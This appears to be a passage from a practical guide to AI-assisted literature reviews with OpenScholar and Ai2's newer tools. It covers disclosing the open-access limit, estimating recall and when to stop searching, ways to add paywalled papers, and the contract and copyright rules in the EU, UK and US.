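> We put the questions in Appendix A to OpenScholar (with GPT-4o and peS2o version 3) on 1 December 2026. Its collection holds full texts only of open-access papers, mainly in English and published from 1970 to October 2024. We therefore also searched Scopus on 2 December 2026, without limits on access, language or date, and found 36 more relevant papers.

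If there was no second search, the limitations section should say so:

> We did not search for paywalled papers by other means, so this review may omit relevant studies whose results differ from those we included.

*AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations using a hybrid regex-LLM extraction pipeline*, a materials science paper, is a good example of how to disclose an open-access restriction. It searched OpenAlex for open-access works only, explained that the PDFs had to be retrievable, and published a list of all 1,041 records with the access status of each. Running the same queries without the filter and reporting both totals would have shown how many works the restriction excluded.

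PRISMA's flow diagram, which tracks papers from the search to the final selection, has a box for "reports not retrieved". According to Rethlefsen and Page, this box should include every report that the reviewers could not obtain, for any reason. A paywalled paper that the reviewers found but could not open therefore belongs there. A paper that no search found appears nowhere in the diagram, so even a correctly filled-in diagram is not evidence that the search was complete.

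Reviewers also need to describe the AI's role. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension to PRISMA that covers the tool's name and version, the full prompts, settings that affect randomness, and how much of the output people checked. The proposal has not been through a formal consensus process.

Cochrane and three other organizations that publish evidence reviews hold review authors responsible for their use of AI. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) says that authors should justify using a tool by showing that it is methodologically sound and suits the particular review. OpenScholar has no published recall figure, so a reviewer's own estimate of recall, with its confidence interval, would be useful evidence.

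### Decide when to stop

Stelfox and colleagues suggest a stopping rule, such as searching until the reviewer has found 80% of the estimated total. In the example, the two searches found 76 of about 100 papers, so the reviewer should keep searching.

The rule works only if the estimate is accurate. After searching two databases, Stelfox and colleagues had 94% of the estimated total of articles for full-text reading and could have stopped. The third database added 12 articles but raised the estimate so much that the share fell to 79%. Among articles that met the final criteria, the team had 40 of an estimated 43, or 93%. Reviewers should base the estimate on papers that meet their final criteria, because those papers determine the review's conclusion.

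A stopping rule should also allow for uncertainty. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* judges rules for a related decision, when to stop reading through search results, by a recall target and a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a rule should stop before reaching the target in no more than 5% of cases. Suppose citation searching in the example raises the number of papers from 76 to 85. That is 85% of the estimated 100, but only 73% of 117, the upper end of the confidence interval. A cautious reviewer with an 80% target would continue, or at least recalculate the estimate with the new source.

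The effort needed to find each new paper can also help a reviewer decide when to stop searching. *LOCATE*, a study of search methods for reviews that researchers keep up to date, uses the "number needed to read", the number of records a reviewer must screen to find one relevant study. If the first round of citation searching yields 9 new papers from 180 records, the number is 20. If the next round yields one from 300, the number is 300, and a third round is probably not worth the time. A high number may also mean that the method is exhausted, so a different source is worth trying before stopping.

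The reviewer can also use the formula for the error in an average to calculate how different the missing papers' results would have to be to change the conclusion. If about 24% of the studies are still missing and all studies have equal weight, the missing studies' average would have to differ from that of the included studies by 0.21 standard deviations to move the overall result by 0.05. If the papers added from the second search had nearly the same average as OpenScholar's, a difference that large is less likely among those still missing. It is still possible if they are the hardest papers to find for a reason connected with their results.

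This argument does not work for questions that one paper can decide, such as whether a drug has a rare side effect or whether any study exists. Even 95% recall misses one relevant paper in twenty. For such questions, the reviewer should search full texts and trial registers and ask specialists before stopping. If nothing is found, the reviewer should conclude that these searches found no such study, not that none exists.

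Many reviewers stop because they run out of time. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* points out that people who stop at an arbitrary point accept lower recall without knowing how low. A reviewer with two overlapping searches can at least estimate recall and report, for example, that the review includes about 76% of the relevant papers, with a plausible range of 65% to 94%.

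## How to bring paywalled papers into a review

A reviewer who has tested an OpenScholar review ends up with a list of papers to read. In the last example, 34 of the 76 papers were paywalled. OpenScholar had cited ten of them, probably from their abstracts alone, and had missed the other 24. There are five main ways to get at their contents:

| Choice | What it adds | Main cost | Permission needed |
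|---|---|---|---|
| Read library copies by hand | Full papers, with tables and reference lists | The reviewer's time | An ordinary subscription |
| Find authors' free manuscripts | The text of some papers, perhaps in an earlier version | Searching and writing to authors | None beyond free access |
| Add papers to a private copy of OpenScholar | Searchable text of papers the reviewer already has | Technical work | A right to copy and process the text |
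| Use a tool whose owner has agreements with publishers | Passages from those publishers' papers | A subscription to the tool | The owner's agreements |
| Give an AI agent library access | New papers as well as the text of known ones | Usage fees, and a risk to the library's access | A subscription that allows automated use |

Copying an article into a search index or sending it to a language model requires permission to process the article as well as permission to read it. A library subscription may grant only permission to read.

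### Read the library's copies

Reading the papers is usually best when there are only a few dozen. At half an hour each, the 34 papers would take 17 hours. The reviewer should start with the ten that OpenScholar cited, because the review already makes claims about them, and then read the largest studies among the other 24. Many libraries without a subscription can borrow articles from other libraries.

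Semantic Scholar can make it quicker to find a copy of each paywalled paper. According to its *Librarian Resources* page, researchers can log in through their institution, and the site works with GetFTR and LibKey, which direct readers to the copies their library pays for. Logging in helps researchers read the papers but doesn't add any text to OpenScholar's collection.

### Look for a free copy

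Some papers whose full text OpenScholar lacks are free elsewhere. OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing* announces downloads of PDFs and structured text for 60 million open-access works. That is about five times as many full texts as Ai2's newest index has, although some are probably theses or in languages other than English. A reviewer should check OpenAlex before paying for a paper.

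If Unpaywall lists a paper as closed, the author may still have a manuscript on a personal website or be willing to send one. Accepted manuscripts usually contain the same results as the published article, but preprints may not. The reviewer should record which version they read and compare its main numbers with the published abstract.

According to its PyPI page, *asta-papers* takes a paper's identifier, looks for a legal free copy in places such as PubMed Central and university repositories, and converts it to text labelled with its licence. Its developers say that it raises the share of biomedical papers recovered from about 22% to 85%. Only 43% of biomedical papers from 2009 to 2024 were open access, so the developers probably tested it on an unusually open set, and a typical reviewer can expect to recover a smaller share.

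### Add papers to a private copy of OpenScholar

OpenScholar's code, model and search index are public, so a research group can run its own copy and add papers to it:

1. Convert each PDF to text, for example with Grobid, the program Ai2 used. The group can keep the tables, which Ai2 removed.
2. Split the text into 250-word passages and attach the paper's title to each.
3. Convert the passages into lists of numbers with OpenScholar's own search model. Lists from a different model would not be comparable with those in the index.
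4. Search the new passages together with the old ones, and let the reranker choose among them.

At 18 passages per paper, the 34 papers would add about 600 passages to the collection's 234 million. The existing index is harder to store because it takes up about 360 gigabytes, assuming it holds 768 two-byte numbers for each passage, a common format for such search models. A group that can't store the index could search its own 600 passages separately and give the best matches to the language model.

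A private copy is useful for questions about details. In the imaginary sleep trial, OpenScholar could now retrieve the sentence about the nine people who stopped because of dizziness. But the copy would do little to help find new papers, because the group can add only those it already has. The limit of ten passages also remains, so the reviewer has to ask narrow questions.

For a single review with 34 papers, setting up the software might take longer than reading the papers. A private copy makes more sense for a group that asks many questions about the same papers or updates a review every few months.

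### What Ai2 has built since OpenScholar

Ai2's newer tools have larger and more recent collections, but they still search the full text only of open-access papers.

Ai2 first made passage search public by offering the kind of full-text index it had developed for OpenScholar through Semantic Scholar's API. Scholar QA, a tool that writes longer reports, uses this search. Information Today Europe's *Ai2 introduces Ai2 ScholarQA* describes an early index of about 8 million papers, in which a paper counted as open access if it was in the open part of S2ORC. Ai2 expected Scholar QA to be most useful in fields where most papers are on arXiv.

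The index had grown to 11.7 million full texts by the time Singh, Chang and colleagues published *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025). Scholar QA then became the report generator in Asta, the research assistant that Ai2 launched in August 2025.

| Tool | Full texts searched | Abstracts searched | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with peS2o version 3 | 9–11 million (estimate) | About 34 million (estimate) | Two live searches |
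| Scholar QA | 11.7 million | Over 100 million | Abstracts of papers cited in the retrieved text |
| Asta's report generator | 12.4 million | About 100 million | The same |
| DR Tulu | The same passage search | Through the passage search and the web | Google search and web pages |

Ai2 gives the figures for Asta. An independent study by Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, puts them at about 108 million abstracts and over 12 million full texts. AIwire (2025) mentions more than 200 million papers, but that is the number of records in the catalogue Asta offers to developers, and its full-text search covers only open-access papers.

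Asta has three advantages over OpenScholar for someone worried about missing papers. Ai2 updates Asta's index weekly, so it doesn't have OpenScholar's October 2024 cut-off. Asta's language model receives up to 50 passages instead of ten. If a retrieved passage cites another paper, Asta can also fetch that paper's abstract and cite it. A paywalled classic that the search missed can therefore appear in a report because an open-access paper cites it, though the report relies on the classic's abstract rather than its full text.

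#### How much full text matters in Asta

Ai2 has published data on which papers Asta cites. According to Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025), in *Making AI citations count with Asta*, papers in the full-text index received 85% of the citations. Only about one in eight of the 100 million papers is in that index. Per paper, those with full text received roughly 40 times as many citations as the rest:

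(85 / 12.4) / (15 / 87.6) ≈ 40

Free access explains only part of this difference. The abstract index includes many obscure papers that nobody would cite in a review, and most of Asta's users are AI researchers, whose literature is largely free. But the design also favours full texts, since the system retrieves up to 256 passages from them and only 20 abstracts. Someone who switches from OpenScholar to Asta gets more recent papers and longer reports, but the same bias towards open-access papers.

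#### DR Tulu

DR Tulu (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) is a small open model that chooses each search itself. It has three tools: Semantic Scholar's passage search, Google search and a program that reads web pages. So it can open a free manuscript that is on an author's website but may be missing from Ai2's index. But on computer science questions, it used the Semantic Scholar search 90% of the time.

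DR Tulu's software can connect to additional databases, including local ones, so a group with licensed papers could add its private index as a tool. This may be easier than extending OpenScholar. DR Tulu scored 88.3 on the successor to ScholarQABench's computer science test, about the same as Scholar QA's 87.7. Shao and colleagues put the cost per question at about $0.002 for DR Tulu and $1.30 for Scholar QA, though Singh and colleagues had reported $0.50 for Scholar QA.

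### What publishers let Ai2 do

Semantic Scholar's *Publishers* page lists more than 50 partnerships, including ones with Springer Nature, Wiley, IEEE and Taylor & Francis. As publicly described, these agreements are too narrow to establish that Ai2's tools can search the publishers' paywalled papers.

Springer Nature promised users the full text of open-access publications and excerpts from subscription content, with a link to the publisher for the rest, in *Springer Nature and Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) expand collaboration* (2019). UKSG (2019), an association of librarians and publishers, described an agreement with HighWire, a company that hosts journals. The agreement let Semantic Scholar analyse and index articles from HighWire's publishers but freely show only their metadata, such as titles and authors.

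These agreements allow Ai2 to process some paywalled text to improve its catalogue, and Webster reports that it was still doing so in 2026. But Singh and colleagues describe the passage search, which supplies the text for Ai2's AI-written answers, as a search of open-access papers. The agreements may therefore help someone find a paywalled paper in Semantic Scholar without giving Scholar QA or Asta any of its text to search or show.

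The two announcements are from 2019, before chatbots made publishers more protective of their text. Ai2 may have other, unpublished terms, so a library that needs a definite answer should ask Ai2 or the publisher.

### Tools that search with publishers' permission

Some publishers now let AI tools search their papers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI model to send requests to an outside database. The papers stay on the publisher's servers, and the model receives only the matching passages.

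Wiley was one of the first large publishers to do this. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch of Wiley's gateway in October 2025. The librarian Aaron Tay tested it with Anthropic's Claude soon afterwards. Tay explains in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* that the gateway covered about 3 million Wiley articles. A typical search returned 20 passages, each with the article's details and a note of whether it had been retracted.

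Tay also found that Claude could not get an article's reference list through the gateway and generally struggled to find a paper's last sentence, because the gateway supplies passages instead of whole articles. In Wiley's own tests, searching for a paper by its DOI failed to return it in the top ten results about 15% of the time, so a failed search does not prove that Wiley lacks the paper.

A gateway to one publisher also leaves out all the others. In the Spanish plume test, 62 of the 102 articles were on Wiley's platform, so a search of Wiley could have found at most 61% of them. Articles on most subjects are less concentrated in a single publisher.

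Other services cover several publishers:

- **Silverchair**, a company that runs websites for scholarly publishers, launched a connection for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in February 2026, according to Price (2026), in *Scholarly Publishing*. It checks what the user's institution subscribes to. Silverchair's *Discovery Bridge* says that users can reach the full published version.
- **GetFTR** lets AI tools check whether a user has access to a paper and then links to it. UKSG's *GetFTR Enables AI Tools to check access rights for academic content* (2026) announced this in January. The link takes a person to the article, so on its own it doesn't allow a model to process the text.
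- **LeapSpace**, from Elsevier, reportedly covers more than 15 million full-text articles, including some from other publishers. Tay had heard of it but did not test it.

Elicit accepts documents that users upload, so a reviewer can add paywalled PDFs without running any software, provided the library's contract allows the upload. Elicit also advertises a search of 138 million papers, though it probably has only the abstracts for many of them.

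Prices for AI access are unsettled. Silverchair, which sells such services and so has a financial interest in the question, argues that libraries should pay separately for AI access because a free add-on would not support a good service. A library therefore can't assume that its existing subscriptions will include AI access.

### Give an AI agent library access

An agent that works in the user's own browser can use the same subscriptions as the user. With a library login, the coding agent Codex's count in the 102-article test rose from 42 to 82. No single publisher's gateway could match this, because the agent moves between publishers and can read whole articles.

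However, the agent acts under a person's account. If it opens hundreds of articles in an hour, the publisher may treat this as bulk downloading and block the account or the whole university. Tay doubts that publishers will be happy to let agents log in to paywalled sites. Libraries will also find it easier to notice agent use, because COUNTER, the body that sets the standard for library usage reports, has committed to counting it separately from use by people (Silverchair, 2026).

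A reviewer should ask the library first, limit the agent to papers that passed title and abstract screening, and keep a log of the papers it opened. The reviewer will also need the log for the methods section.

### Permission to read and permission to process

The first thing to check is the library's contract with the publisher. Subscriptions commonly let people read, print and save single articles but forbid systematic downloading. Some allow text mining, often through a separate service, and some restrict the use of articles with AI tools. The terms differ between publishers, and between universities subscribing to the same publisher.

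#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a university group could probably build a private index of subscribed articles even if its contract forbids text mining. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for text and data mining in scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies for purposes that include verifying results, as long as they store them securely. Under Article 7, publishers cannot enforce contract terms that contradict this exception.

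Companies generally have to rely on Article 4, which allows mining for any purpose unless the publisher has reserved its rights. Neither provision lets anyone publish the copied papers.

The UK has a narrower exception in section 29A of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. It covers copying for non-commercial research by people with lawful access, and contracts cannot override it. But the researcher can't transfer the copy to anyone else without permission, so sending passages to an outside company's language model might break this rule. OpenScholar's small model avoids the problem because it can run on the group's own computer.

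#### The United States

US law has no specific exception for text mining in research, so courts decide whether the copying is fair use. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that copying whole books to make them searchable was fair use. These rulings support treating a private search index as fair use, but neither case involved a language model writing answers from the retrieved text.

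Trial courts considered AI more directly in 2025 and reached mixed results:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. The judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.
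- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected a fair-use defence by a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed, so anyone relying on this ruling should check for a later decision.

A researcher's index of 34 subscribed articles is far smaller than anything in these cases and doesn't compete with any publisher's product. That makes fair use more plausible, though not certain. *Bartz* is a reason to avoid pirated copies, even for research. Fair use is a defence only against a copyright claim, so a university that promised not to mine the articles could still be in breach of contract.

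| What the reviewer does | Under the subscription | EU university | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads articles and describes their findings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copies articles into a private index | Depends on the contract | Probably allowed for research despite the contract | Plausibly fair use, but the contract can forbid it |
| Sends passages to an outside company's model | Depends on the contract | Unclear | Unclear, and the contract can forbid it |
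| Publishes the index with the full articles | Normally forbidden | Needs the publishers' permission | Almost certainly needs permission |

The licence for Asta's developer tools (Ai2, 2025) allows only academic and non-commercial research and forbids copying the underlying collection. A pharmaceutical company therefore can't use the tools for a commercial review, even though the papers are free to read.

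### The case for staying with open papers

Restricting the collection to open papers respects publishers' licences and lets readers check the sources, rerun the system and use it without a subscription.

#### Anyone can check the sources

*Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms*, the menopause review that used only free full texts, shows how checking can justify that restriction and what its drawbacks are. The review started from 472 records and included 12 studies. Its authors call their open-access rule "an access-based rather than a scientific eligibility criterion" and admit that it may cause selection bias, a risk they considered when rating the certainty of the evidence. Their highest priority for any update is to search more databases and lift the restriction.

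They also expected to miss psychological and psychiatric research because it appears more often in subscription journals. Only five of the 12 included studies measured anxiety separately, and the review rates the evidence on anxiety as very uncertain. Some of that shortage may be due to the restriction, but checking the review's numbers would not tell a reader whether research on anxiety is scarce or mostly paywalled.

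#### Anyone can rerun the system

Min-Yen Kan, who leads the research group WING NUS, told *Science* that releasing open-source research like OpenScholar is important "because it is replicable". Kan was referring to the system, whose code and data are public, but replicability also depends on the papers, and Ai2 can share the collection more easily without paywalled text.

Results from the newer tools are harder to reproduce. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions about research evaluation to Asta on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November. The reports cited about 26 papers on average in the first round and 27 in the second, but the papers differed notably. Asta cited 38 papers the first time and 29 the second when asked whether open access increases citations. It was not replicable despite its open-access collection, because the language model's output varies and Ai2 updates the index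 weekly. Ai2 can also change or withdraw the developer tools without notice.

A saved copy of OpenScholar, with a fixed collection and a local model, comes closer to Kan's ideal. But even a perfectly repeatable search misses the same papers every time. Replicability lets other people find these gaps, but someone still has to add the missing papers.

#### Keep the open and paywalled evidence separate

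A reviewer can include paywalled papers and still keep most of these advantages. The reviewer first runs OpenScholar on a named version of the collection and saves the passages it retrieves, then adds the paywalled papers in a separate table, with a page number and a short quotation for each result. Readers without a subscription can still check the quotation. A reviewer who calculates an average should give it with and without the paywalled studies.

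### Which choice suits which review

Open-access papers are enough for teaching, for a first look at a subject, and for readers without library access. They also suit a study of OpenScholar itself, since other researchers need to be able to repeat it.

For the background section of a research article, the author should personally read the main paywalled papers. There are rarely more than a few dozen, and the author is responsible for describing them correctly anyway.

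A reviewer looking for details, such as which of 500 studies used a certain instrument, can't read all the papers quickly and won't find the answer in most abstracts. For these questions, an agent with library access, or a tool that searches publishers' full texts, is worth the cost if the contract permits it. The reviewer should then check a sample of the papers, including some in which the tool found nothing.

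A systematic review needs the full text of every study that seems eligible, paywalled or not. A private index can help the team find a particular outcome in papers it already has, but two people should still extract the results from the articles themselves.

Companies have the fewest free options. Ai2's developer tools exclude commercial work, and the EU's research exception does not normally cover a company's own projects. A company that needs paywalled papers will usually have to buy a licence that explicitly includes text mining and AI use.
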